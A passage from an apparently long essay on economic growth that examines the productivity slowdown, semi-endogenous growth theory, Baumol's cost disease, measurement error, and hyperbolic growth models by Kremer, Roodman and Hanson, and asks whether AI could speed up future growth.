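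Private investment also weakened. Investors valued firms less highly relative to the cost of capital, and many companies carried more debt than before. Judging by how quickly poorer countries have converged in the past, fading catch-up explains only about a quarter of the decline in growth forecasts, less than China's example might suggest. The five largest emerging economies accounted for 0.8 of the 1.8 percentage points by which the IMF cut its five-year-ahead forecast for world growth between 2008 and 2024, so emerging economies have slowed by more than catch-up explains.

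Li and Noureldin expected world growth of 2.8 percent by 2030 without reforms or major technical advances, against an average of 3.8 percent in 2000–19. The IMF's regular forecasts have been a little higher and have hardly changed. In April 2024 it expected growth of just above 3 percent in 2029. A year later it expected an average of 3.2 percent for 2027–30, according to *Global economic weakness persisted in 2024*, a review by the Turkish industry survey ISO 500. The IMF's 2026 projection for 2031 is nearly the same. The forecasters evidently do not expect productivity to recover enough to outweigh ageing and slower growth in China.

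## Why productivity growth slowed in the richest countries

By 1973 Western Europe and Japan had copied much of what they could from the United States, so their growth increasingly depended on new technology. Productivity growth at the frontier slowed at about the same time. It sped up in the United States for a decade from 1995, then slowed again. Economists disagree about why, and some doubt that growth at the frontier has slowed at all.

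### Productivity growth by period

*Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson 2016) divides postwar U.S. history into four periods and compares productivity growth in the latest two with that of 30 OECD countries, most of them European. The table adds Maddison's figures for Western Europe in 1950–73 and 1973–98. All figures show growth in output per hour, in percent a year.

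| Period | United States | Western Europe | 30 OECD countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–73 | 2.7 | 4.8 | – |
| 1974–94 | 1.5 | 2.3 | – |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8 | – | 2.6 |
| 2005–15 | 1.3 | – | 1.4 |

Productivity growth fell after 2004 in all of the 30 countries except Spain. The financial crisis made the fall look worse, but even without 2008 and 2009, growth fell from 2.6 to 1.9 percent and slowed in 25 of the 30 countries. American productivity growth has since picked up a little. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, puts it at 1.6 percent a year since 2007.

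Most of the American slowdown was in total factor productivity. *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, 2016) found that output per hour in American business grew 1.8 percentage points more slowly in 2004–14 than in 1995–2004. Total factor productivity accounts for 1.3 of those points, and slower growth in capital accounts for most of the rest.

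In their figures, total factor productivity also grew 0.5 percent a year in both 1978–95 and 2004–14, compared with 1.8 percent in between. Fernald therefore calls the second slowdown a "return to normal" after an exceptional decade of gains from computers. If that is right, underlying productivity growth at the American frontier has slowed only once, in the 1970s, and the puzzle is why it never recovered for long.

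### Ideas and the people who look for them

A computer makes one worker more productive, and a thousand workers need a thousand computers. A better way of designing computers helps any number of workers at once. Output per head therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, however many people share it, and people have to find those ideas. A simple equation describes how quickly they do so:

g(A) = θ × S × A^(−β)

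Here A is the stock of ideas, which economists usually measure by total factor productivity, and g(A) is its growth rate. S is the number of researchers, θ is a constant, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as ideas accumulate. Research productivity, the rate of technical improvement per unit of research effort, is θ × A^(−β). If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers keeps A growing at the same rate, but if β is positive, each further 1 percent increase in A takes more researchers than the last.

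Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the research effort behind it. They defined effort as research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, or growth of roughly 35 percent a year. That pace held from the early 1970s to the 2010s, but by the end it required 18 times as many researchers. Research productivity therefore fell to an eighteenth of its starting level, a decline of about 7 percent a year, or a halving every ten years.

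Other fields show the same pattern. Crop yields kept rising at a fairly steady rate while research on seeds and farming multiplied. In medicine, the number of new drugs approved per unit of research effort fell to about a fifth of its 1970 level. Bloom and colleagues also found that research productivity fell within most firms. For the American economy as a whole, it halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growth constant.

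The estimate for the whole economy matters most, because research productivity could fall in every field and still hold steady overall if new fields replaced old ones quickly enough. When steam engines became hard to improve, for example, engineers moved on to electric motors. But research productivity has fallen across the whole economy.

The equation also gives the rate of growth that an economy can sustain. For g(A) to stay constant, S must grow fast enough to cancel the fall in A^(−β), which means growing at β times the growth rate of A. Rearranged:

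g(A) = g(S) / β

The number of researchers can grow faster than the population for a while, as people move into research from other work. But researchers' share of the population can't rise forever, so their number eventually grows only as fast as the population, at a rate n, and long-run growth is n / β. Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is about 3 for the whole American economy. With population growth of 1 percent a year, technology would then advance by only a third of a percent a year. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth theory, because growth comes from research inside the economy, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the theory takes as given.

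If the number of researchers stopped growing altogether, progress would fade slowly. Solving the equation with S held constant gives:

g(t) = g(0) / (1 + β × g(0) × t)

If growth started at 1.3 percent a year and β were 3, growth would halve after 26 years and fall to a third of its starting rate after 51 years.

American growth has been much faster than population alone could sustain. Jones (2024), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, divided the growth of output per head since the 1950s, about 2 percent a year, into its sources:

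| Source | Points a year |
|---|---|
| Larger share of people and spending going into research | 0.7 |
| More education and skills | 0.5 |
| Better use of talent | 0.3 |
| Population growth, and so more researchers | 0.3 |
| Larger share of the population in work | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.0 |

Only the contribution from population growth, 0.3 points or 15 percent of the total, can continue indefinitely. The other sources of growth eventually run out, including better use of talent. In 1952 Sandra Day O'Connor, later a Supreme Court justice, graduated third in her class at Stanford Law School, and the only job a private firm offered her was as a legal secretary. White men made up 94 percent of American doctors, lawyers and managers in 1960 and 60 percent in 2010. Opening these jobs to everyone else raised output for decades, but the gains end once the barriers are gone. Gains from education are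 also limited, because people can't keep spending more of their lives in school.

Some of these sources had already weakened by the second slowdown. The number of researchers in the United States grew by 3.2 percent a year from 1981 to 2002 and by 2.1 percent a year from 2002 to 2014. In Japan the rate fell from 3.3 to 0.5 percent. The theory explains the 1970s less well, because research productivity declines gradually, whereas productivity growth dropped within a few years. The theory also allows for growth to revive. China and India each have as many people as the United States, Europe and Japan together, and many of their potential researchers have never had the chance to do research. Software that did research itself could have a larger effect, since the amount of research would no longer depend on population.

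Some researchers doubt that the slowdown came from ideas becoming harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years and found that firms now obtain more patents per unit of research spending. Firms that patent more still become more productive, about as reliably as before, but the growth that remains after allowing for patents has declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly argues that ideas may just have become harder to sell.

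Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since a firm can split one invention into several patents or file patents mainly to block rivals. Fort and colleagues do not dispute that the economy gets less growth from its research than it used to, but they disagree with Bloom and colleagues about where the loss occurs. If the difficulty lies in putting ideas to use, an AI that produces thousands of good ideas will add less to growth.

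### The shift to services

Total growth can slow even if every industry keeps improving at the same rate. The American economists William Baumol and William Bowen described the mechanism in a 1966 study of the performing arts. Playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes as it did in Mozart's time, but the musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere or they will leave for other work. The price of a concert therefore rises relative to that of a shirt. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it also affects teaching, nursing and many other services.

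Imagine an economy with 100 workers, 60 making goods and 40 providing services. Output per worker grows by 3 percent a year in goods and 0.5 percent in services. Wages are the same in both, and labour is the only cost, so the share of workers in each sector equals its share of spending. Total productivity growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by those shares:

0.60 × 3 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 2.0 percent

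Now suppose people want goods and services in fixed proportions, say one doctor's visit for every ten shirts. Because output per worker rises about 2.5 percent a year faster in goods, the number of service workers for each goods worker has to rise at that rate to keep the proportions the same. After 50 years the ratio has gone from 0.67 to 2.28, so about 30 workers make goods and 70 provide services. Total growth is then:

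0.30 × 3 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 1.25 percent

Overall productivity growth has fallen by more than a third, although growth has not slowed in either sector. If the decline continued, overall growth would approach 0.5 percent, the rate of the slower-growing sector.

The result depends on how easily people can replace services with goods, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If cheap shirts made people content with fewer visits to the doctor, spending would move towards goods and total growth would rise. Cost disease occurs only if the elasticity is below 1, and the growing share of services in rich countries' spending suggests that it is.

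The shift to services can slow productivity growth, but its effect has been small. Byrne and colleagues removed the shift by recalculating American total factor productivity growth with each industry's weight held at its 1987 level, and the result differed from actual growth by only a few hundredths of a point. From 1987 to 2013, the share of business output from services and other industries whose output is hard to measure rose by about 10 percentage points, and productivity in these industries grew about 2 points a year more slowly than in the rest. That would lower total growth by 0.2 points by the end of the period, with only about 0.1 points of the drop coming between the computer boom and the years after it. These figures overstate the effect, because spending also moved towards the services that were improving faster, and after 2007 productivity grew faster in the hard-to-measure industries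 than elsewhere.

Earlier studies of the American slowdown in the 1970s also found that changes in the mix of industries mattered little. Changes within industries mattered much more, as about two thirds of industries slowed after 2004. The shift to services takes a few tenths of a percentage point off growth over several decades, so it can't explain a sudden fall of more than a percentage point.

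### Gordon's great inventions

The American economist Robert Gordon argues that the fast growth before the slowdown was the exception. In his 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, he attributes that growth to a cluster of inventions between 1870 and 1970 that included electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water, modern chemicals and medicines, and the telephone. Many of them date from before 1900, but it took decades to rearrange factories around electric motors and to lay pipes and roads in cities. Productivity therefore grew fastest from about 1920 to 1970.

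Many of these changes could happen only once. Running water frees a family from carrying buckets, and no later improvement to the tap can save as much labour. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet airliner by the late 1950s, and passengers today fly no faster. Gordon argues that computers have changed communication, entertainment and office work but have done much less for food, housing, transport and the other things people spend money on. He regards the computer boom of 1995–2004 as a brief interruption to a slowdown that began in the 1970s.

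His account fits the timing of the first slowdown better than falling research productivity or the shift to services does, and it has some direct support. An earlier study by Fernald found that building the interstate highways raised American productivity growth substantially in the 1950s and 1960s, but that the effect ran out once the highways had connected the country's cities.

Gordon's forecast of slow growth is harder to defend than his account of the past. The old inventions can't be repeated, but others as large might follow, and nobody in 1870 could have listed what electricity would do. Syverson also notes that the gains from electricity and engines came in several waves separated by slow years, so one burst from computers need not be the last. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* contrasts Gordon with the economist Tyler Cowen, who also thinks that America used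 up its easy gains but expects the stagnation to pass. Both views fit the years since 1973 equally well, because they differ only about what comes next.

### Could the slowdown be a measurement error?

The second slowdown came as smartphones, online maps and free video spread to most households. GDP values goods at their market price, so it largely leaves out what people gain from free ones. Some economists therefore suspect that productivity kept growing without showing up in the statistics.

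Measurement error can explain a slowdown only if the error grew. If the statistics had missed half a point of growth in both periods, true American productivity growth would have been 3.3 percent and then 1.8, still a fall of 1.5 points. Statisticians missed a lot in earlier decades. Video recorders and mobile phones entered the American consumer price index about ten years after they went on sale, when their prices had fallen by some 80 percent. In the 1990s an official commission estimated that the index was overlooking quality improvements worth at least half a percent a year.

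To test whether gains missing from the statistics could explain the slowdown, Syverson calculated that American output in 2015 would have been 2.7 trillion dollars higher, or 8,400 dollars per person, had productivity kept growing at its 1995–2004 pace. He found that most published estimates of what internet users gain beyond what they pay are less than 5 percent of that amount. The largest estimate is based on the value of the time people spend online. Syverson updated it, generously assuming that every hour of leisure is worth the average after-tax wage, and still got only 842 billion dollars, less than a third of the missing output.

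Syverson's other tests also count against the idea. Productivity growth did not slow more in countries where more households had broadband or where digital industries were larger. To fill the gap, the American industries that make digital products would have had to grow by about 380 percent between 2004 and 2015, but their measured growth was 64 percent. Syverson also checked whether firms were paying workers to make things that they gave away, which would push measured income above measured output. Income did exceed output, but this began in 1998, during the boom, and the extra income went to profits instead of wages.

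Byrne and colleagues instead corrected the statistics directly. They used better price indexes for computers, communications equipment and software, and counted spending on training, branding and reorganisation as investment. Then they made rougher corrections for internet access, online shopping, globalisation and shale oil and gas. The figures are for output per hour in American business, in percent a year.

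| | 1995–2004 | 2004–14 | Fall, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| With corrected investment | 3.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| With all corrections | 3.7 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

The corrections raise growth in both periods but make the slowdown slightly larger. In the late 1990s the United States made many of its own computers and phones, so underestimating their quality meant underestimating American output. By 2014 it imported most of them. The manufacture of computers and communications equipment had fallen from 2.9 to 0.5 percent of business output, so errors in their prices had much less effect on measured growth.

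Software and specialised equipment, whose prices are hardest to measure, now make up most investment in information technology, so the corrections are less certain for recent years. When Byrne and colleagues assumed that software prices had fallen 5 percentage points a year faster after 2004 than the statistics showed, estimated productivity growth rose by only 0.1 percentage points. They also argue that free online services belong with leisure activities such as watching television, because they make life better without making an hour of paid work more productive.

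The case against measurement error is therefore strong for the slowdown after 2004 but weaker for the one after 1973, which neither Syverson nor Byrne and colleagues set out to test. The economist Zvi Griliches pointed out in 1994 that the earlier slowdown was concentrated in industries whose output is hard to measure. After 2004, growth fell most in wholesale and retail trade and other industries that statisticians measure relatively well.

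### Two percent a year for 150 years

American output per head has grown by about 2 percent a year since the 1870s, or nearly twentyfold over 150 years. On a logarithmic scale, where steady growth makes a straight line, the Great Depression and the Second World War appear as large swings, while the slowdown of the 1970s is barely visible. On this reading, growth in the richest countries has no clear downward trend, and world growth slowed mainly because catch-up growth faded, the planned economies collapsed and population grew more slowly.

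However, such a chart can hide a recent slowdown. If growth fell from 2 to 1.5 percent a year, output per head would be only about 7 percent below the old trend after 15 years. On a scale that covers a sixteenfold rise, that gap is less than 3 percent of the chart's height.

Output per head has also grown more steadily than productivity. Between the Golden Age and the quarter-century after it, growth in American output per hour slowed by about 1.3 percentage points, but growth in output per head slowed by only about half a point. The difference came from hours worked per inhabitant, which fell during the Golden Age and then rose as women took paid jobs and the large postwar generation reached working age. That rise was another one-time gain, and ageing is now reversing part of it. The 2 percent trend is real, but it does not show that technology has advanced at a constant pace.

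Over those 150 years, Americans adopted electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet, but growth never stayed above 2 percent for long. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing. As each technology became harder to improve, the next arrived in time to make up for it. AI could then be the latest in the series and hold growth at 2 percent for a while longer. Jones calls this view pessimistic but possible.

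In the equation for ideas, a major invention would raise θ, the constant in research productivity, while the growing stock of ideas kept lowering research productivity. In the example above, where the number of researchers stops growing, technical progress falls from 1.3 to 0.65 percent a year over 26 years. If AI's contribution rose from zero to 0.65 percentage points over the same period, growth would not change, which is the offset outcome at the frontier. AI would by then supply half of technical progress.

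The suggestion is hard to test because nobody can observe how America would have grown without electricity. It also requires an explanation of why great inventions kept arriving at roughly the pace needed to hold growth at 2 percent. Part of the answer may be that firms move their researchers out of exhausted fields and into promising ones. Another part, by Jones's own accounting, is that education, the share of people doing research and the use of talent all improved over the second half of the period, so inventions need not have sustained growth alone.

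Syverson (2026) reads the history more hopefully. He describes AI as plausibly the newest general purpose technology, one with uses across most of the economy, and notes that earlier ones sped up productivity growth. The two accounts are compatible if those accelerations were temporary. The computer boom, for example, nearly doubled American productivity growth for ten years, but growth then fell back to about its earlier rate.

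In his 2026 essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth rather than only sustain the old rate, though he expects tasks that remain hard to automate to slow the process. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) emphasises that delay. The comparison with electricity is weakest for research. Electric motors and computers took over hauling, weaving and arithmetic, but people still had to come up with new inventions, and their numbers limited how fast the stock of ideas could grow.

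## What past growth rates can and cannot predict

The simplest way to forecast growth is to extend a past trend, and the result depends on how far back the trend goes. World growth has fallen since 1950. American output per head has grown by a steady 2 percent a year since the 1870s. Over thousands of years, growth in world output has sped up enormously. All three descriptions are accurate, but extending them gives forecasts for 2050 that range from 2 percent a year to infinity.

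### Three trends and their forecasts

World economic growth averaged 4.9, 3.0, 3.3 and 2.9 percent in the four periods since 1950 that have figures weighted by purchasing power. A straight line through these averages falls by a little under 0.3 points a decade, which would bring growth down to about 2.0 percent in 2050 and 0.7 percent in 2100. Leaving out the Golden Age of 1950 to 1973 makes the line flat at 3.1 percent and raises the forecast for 2050 by about one point.

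If American output per head keeps growing by 2 percent a year and other countries eventually stop catching up, world output will grow by 2 percent a year plus population growth. But this steady trend comes from one country. *Long term economic growth rates* (Free Range Stats, 2026) charts the same kind of data and shows Japan booming and then stagnating, and China taking off only in the 1970s. Economists have good reason to focus on the United States, which has been at the frontier for most of the period, but 150 years of steady growth in one country is weaker evidence than it might seem.

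The longest trend looks nothing like the other two. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double, and then to double again, using rounded estimates by the economist Brad DeLong:

| Doubling completed | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

The next doubling after 1975 took 20 years, whereas anyone extending this series at the time would have expected it to take perhaps ten. The doubling after that took longer than 20 years.

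| Trend extended | Growth in 2050 |
|---|---|
| World output since 1950 | about 2.0 percent |
| World output since 1973 | about 3.1 percent |
| US output per head since the 1870s | 2 percent per head, probably 2 to 3 percent in total |
| World output since 10,000 BC | infinite by 2047 |

The last row comes from a serious statistical model. Its forecast is impossible, but the reasoning behind it is the main historical argument for expecting growth to accelerate.

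### Kremer's feedback between population and ideas

For most of history, better technology led to more people rather than richer ones. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model of how this could make growth speed up. Output depends on technology A and population p, with a fixed amount of land:

output = A × p^α

Here α is less than 1, so output per head falls as more people share the land. Kremer assumed, following the economist Thomas Malthus, that population grows until income per head is back at subsistence. Population then grows 1 / (1 − α) times as fast as technology. He also assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use the result, so that technology grows at a rate θ × p. Putting the two together gives:

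g(p) = θ × p / (1 − α)

In Kremer's data, the growth rate of population is roughly proportional to population. Population grew by about 0.005 percent a year in 10,000 BC, when there were 4 million people, by 0.25 percent in 1500, when there were 425 million, and by 2.0 percent in 1960, when there were 3 billion. Growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people.

He also found a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island off from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions, which could support more people, should have developed better technology. In 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by land area. The Tasmanians had lost the ability to make bone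 tools, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier.

Kremer put the odds of getting this order by chance at 1 in 120. That is suggestive, but five regions are a very small sample, and a large landmass has other advantages, such as more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

### Why accelerating growth reaches infinity

Kremer's equation is a special case of a more general one, in which y is population or output, s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth responds to size:

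g = s × y^B

If B is zero, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If B is positive, growth is hyperbolic. Each doubling then multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so the next doubling takes less time. With B equal to 1, if the first doubling takes 100 years, the next three take roughly 50, 25 and 12.5 years. Infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years, because 100 + 50 + 25 + … adds up to 200.

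Calculus gives the exact date. The equation says that dy/dt = s × y^(1+B), and integrating from a starting value y(0) gives:

y(t)^(−B) = y(0)^(−B) − s × B × t

The right-hand side shrinks steadily and reaches zero at a definite time, when y must be infinite. Since the starting growth rate g(0) is s × y(0)^B, that time is:

t = 1 / (B × g(0))

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a growth curve to 2,000 years of population estimates and predicted, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead slowed to about 0.9 percent a year.

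### How falling birth rates broke the loop

Kremer's simple model can't hold forever, because people can only have children so fast. Once technology improves faster than population can grow, income per head has to rise. When people are poor, more children survive as incomes rise, but above a certain income people have fewer children as they get richer, because their time becomes more valuable and they spend more on educating each child. When Kremer added this pattern to his model, the model's population growth rose for a long time, peaked and then fell.

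From that point, more ideas raise people's incomes instead of producing ever more people. The number of potential inventors stops accelerating, and so does technology. In the earlier equation for ideas, growth then settles at n / β, where n is the population growth rate and β is the difficulty of finding ideas.

The timing fits this explanation quite well. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report by Tom Davidson, considers the explanation at length. In a summary, Davidson dates the break in the richer countries to about 1880. Growth in output per head at the frontier has been roughly constant since 1900. World growth kept rising until the Golden Age because other countries were catching up. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since fallen by more than half.

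If this account is right, growth accelerated for thousands of years because of a mechanism that no longer works. Davidson argues that AI could restart that mechanism, with AI systems taking the place of additional people.

### Roodman's model and its missing growth

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted the same kind of equation to world output instead of population, using estimates from 10,000 BC to 2019. Earlier work had treated history as a smooth curve with errors around it. Roodman made the shocks part of the process, so that a plague or the fall of an empire can delay everything that follows. In simplified form:

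g = s × y^B + δ + random shock

The term δ stands for steady losses, such as knowledge that people forget. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, which means each doubling of output raised the growth rate by about 46 percent. With 2019 output as the starting point, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95 percent confidence range of 16 years either way. The estimated chance that output never becomes infinite is 1 in 10^69.

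That tiny number is calculated by assuming the equation is true, so it does not test whether the equation is true. The date also depends on the data used. It becomes 2060 if the series goes back a million years and includes yearly figures after 1950, and 2175 if the model uses population instead of output.

To see where history departed from the pattern, Roodman fitted the model to the data before each date and compared its predictions with what came next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 percent of the simulated paths. Output since 1960 has been low compared with those paths, especially since 1990. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a more accessible account, Roodman (2020) concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

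If B is 0.55 and the world economy follows a smooth curve to infinity in 2047, it should grow by almost 9 percent in 2026. Forecasters expect a little over 3 percent. Starting instead from the 3.5 percent growth of 2025, the formula for the time to infinity gives 52 years, which puts infinity in the late 2070s. The 2047 date assumes that growth first jumps back to a path it left decades ago.

AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds a similar shortfall with a slightly different version of the rule. That version predicts infinite growth in the late twentieth century when applied to growth between 1300 and 1950, and around 2100 when applied to growth between 500 and 1000.

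Roodman takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that it leaves out something that starts to matter at high growth rates, such as natural resources, rather than as a forecast. When he added resources that production uses up, output in one simulation rose sharply and then collapsed to zero. He concludes more broadly that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

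He also argues that steady growth is harder to explain than accelerating growth. Standard models produce steady growth only because economists assume that some input, usually population or technology, grows steadily. American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s without an obvious fall in economic growth per head. His argument is a fair challenge to the view that 2 percent growth is a law of nature. But if the steady trend is unexplained, growth could slow as easily as it could speed up.

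### Hanson's growth eras

The economist Robin Hanson describes the same history as a few long eras of constant growth separated by jumps. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted three eras to two million years of output estimates. These figures are from a revision of May 2000:

| Era | Doubling time | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
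| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson dates the dominance of industry so late because he defines it as the point when the new way of growing contributes more to output than the old one, and he finds that this transition was very gradual.

Farming economies grew about 250 times as fast as hunting ones, and industrial economies grow about 140 times as fast as farming ones. If the next jump is of similar size, output will double every one to three weeks. The abstract of the final version of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) mentions a doubling time in days and describes the evidence for it as weak.

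The forecast is even less reliable than that. The model behind it gives the industrial era a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of 11.6 percent a year. The world economy should have been approaching that rate for decades, but it has moved away from it since 1973. Hanson also fitted a version with four eras, which matches the data almost equally well. In that version, the industrial era has a doubling time of 15 years, close to the Golden Age rate, and the next era's doubling time could be anything from about 18 days to four years. Models that fit the past almost equally well can therefore predict doubling times that differ by a factor of 100.

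Hanson's approach did pass one test. When fitted only to data up to 1900, the version with four eras predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and it actually grew 37-fold. But the industrial era was well under way by 1900, so the test shows only that the model can project an era that has already begun, not that it can predict the next one.

### Doubts about the ancient data

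Nobody measured world output before modern times. DeLong (1998) combined population estimates with Maddison's figures for income since 1820 to extend the world output series back a million years. Many other series share the same sources. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), from What We Owe the Future, finds only two serious attempts to estimate long-run world growth, DeLong's and Maddison's. Maddison's figures before 1500 rely heavily on a population atlas from 1978, which Kremer and Roodman also used.

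Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traces Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel agrees that growth rose around the Industrial Revolution but finds almost no evidence that it had been accelerating for thousands of years before. A single jump in growth explains the data at least as well as a long acceleration does.

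Whether population growth sped up or slowed down before 1500 depends on the estimate for the year 1. In Kremer's figures, population grew from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in the year 1, or by 0.037 percent a year, and then to 425 million in 1500, or by 0.061 percent a year, so growth sped up. If there were instead 255 million people in the year 1, half as many again, the two rates become 0.042 and 0.034 percent, and growth slowed down. One database that Roodman used gives the uncertainty for that year as 75 percent in either direction.

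Kremer's model also depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, and his simplest version assumes they don't. If the model includes the difficulty β from the equation for ideas, population growth is proportional to p raised to the power 1 − β × (1 − α), where 1 − α is land's share of income. If β is 3, as Bloom and colleagues estimate for the modern United States, and land's share is a third, the power is zero and growth doesn't accelerate. If land's share is a tenth, the power is 0.7 and growth still explodes. Garfinkel argues more generally that recent estimates can remove the acceleration from the model.

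In a comment on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. But he pointed out that in the best data, from 1500 onwards, growth speeds up over several centuries, and a model with a few eras of constant growth fits that pattern badly. Such a model also has more parameters to adjust, so it should fit the data better even if it is wrong.

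Christiano is right that growth accelerated over centuries rather than suddenly. But the period from 1500 to 1960 contains only one acceleration, and a single slow transition would look much the same in that data as the last stretch of a very old trend of accelerating growth. We could tell the two apart with reliable figures for ancient growth, but the existing estimates are widely distrusted.

### Growth by constant amounts

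Economists usually assume that modern productivity grows by a constant percentage each year, but Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that it grows by a constant amount, like the savings of someone who puts away 100 dollars a month and earns no interest. Productivity then keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls.

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, tested this on total factor productivity in 23 countries. If American productivity in 1947 counts as 1, it has risen by about 0.025 each year since. Its growth rate is therefore:

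g = 0.025 / (1 + 0.025 × t)

where t is the number of years since 1947. Growth starts at 2.5 percent, halves after 40 years when productivity has doubled, and reaches 0.8 percent in 2026. No slowdown needs explaining, because nothing has changed except the size of the total. In most of the countries the additive model made better predictions, and the forecasting errors of the usual model over ten years were 30 to 60 percent larger.

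Extended to 2100, the formula gives productivity growth of about 0.5 percent a year. More productive economies can afford more capital, which would add to growth, but output per head would still grow by only about 0.8 percent a year.

However, the yearly additions have changed size before. In the American data they roughly tripled between the 1930s and 1950, a change neither model could have predicted. Over longer periods, Philippon finds straight segments with different slopes. The additive model is therefore a good guide to growth between technological revolutions, but it doesn't explain what starts one.

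### Long-range projections

Conventional projections of world growth this century add the trend in output per person in the most advanced economies to a forecast of population growth. Roodman gives a typical example. American output per person has grown by 1.7 percent a year since 1820, and even the United Nations' high projection shows population growth falling to 0.7 percent by 2100, for a total of 2.4 percent. Most economists who reason this way expect world growth of 2.5 percent a year or less.

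The economists Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson modelled output per head in 113 countries since 1900 and found that even this much data leaves a very wide range of plausible outcomes for the next hundred years. The range is wide because small differences in the growth rate compound. After a century, output per head is 2.7 times as high if it grows by 1 percent a year and 19 times as high if it grows by 3 percent.

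Even a wide range of this kind mostly reflects variation within the period the model covers. Data since 1900 include depressions, wars and rapid catch-up growth, but no tenfold acceleration of the whole world economy. A model fitted to these data will imply that explosive growth is practically impossible, while Roodman's model, fitted to 12,000 years of data, implies that it is certain.

Davidson used his judgement to weigh both kinds of evidence. In estimates published by Open Philanthropy in 2021, he gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause explosive growth this century. He also gave at least a 25 percent chance that by 2100 the world economy would be doubling only about every 50 years, or growing 1.4 percent a year. Much of the first estimate depended on when AI would be able to replace human workers, and AI has advanced a great deal since 2021.

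### "Growth has slowed for decades, so AI will not speed it up"

Extrapolating from past growth rates has worked well over short horizons. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected progress in computing to raise growth, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds no such rise in the United States. American growth this century exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, during a housing boom, and in 2021, after the pandemic recession. In early 2018, the World Economic Forum's *Why economists and scientists disagree on long-term growth* called a significant pickup in productivity growth within five years quite plausible, partly because of AI. World growth averaged only 2.9 percent in 2020–25, partly because of the pandemic.

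Extrapolating past growth rates has sometimes failed badly over longer horizons. In Kremer's data, world population grew by 0.14 percent a year from 1000 to 200 BC, but by only 0.04 percent a year over the next thousand years. If those figures are roughly right, a forecaster in the year 800 could have pointed to a thousand-year slowdown and wrongly predicted that growth would stay slow.

The slowdown predicts slow growth in the future only if its causes persist and AI leaves them in place. Several of those causes were one-time events, including the end of catch-up growth in Western Europe and Japan and the Soviet collapse. They explain why growth is lower than in the Golden Age, but they are no reason to expect it to stay low regardless of what happens to technology.

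Ageing populations and the rising difficulty of research are persistent causes of slow growth, because production and research need people and the supply of people is growing more slowly. AI would weaken both causes only if it could do much of that work. The growth figures since 1973 can't show whether people will build such AI, since none existed for most of that time.

A more careful version of the argument compares AI with electricity and computers. The comparison makes it reasonable to start by assuming that AI will offset the slowdown in growth, but it holds only if people still have to do the inventing.

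### "Growth has jumped before, so it will again"

If the growth rate has jumped twice since 10,000 BC, with farming and with industry, then two jumps in 120 centuries suggest a chance of less than 2 percent that another will begin in the next hundred years. Counting in doublings of world output instead of centuries gives a chance of around 40 percent. Output has doubled between 15 and 16 times since 10,000 BC, or about eight times per jump, and at 3 percent growth it will double about four more times in the next century.

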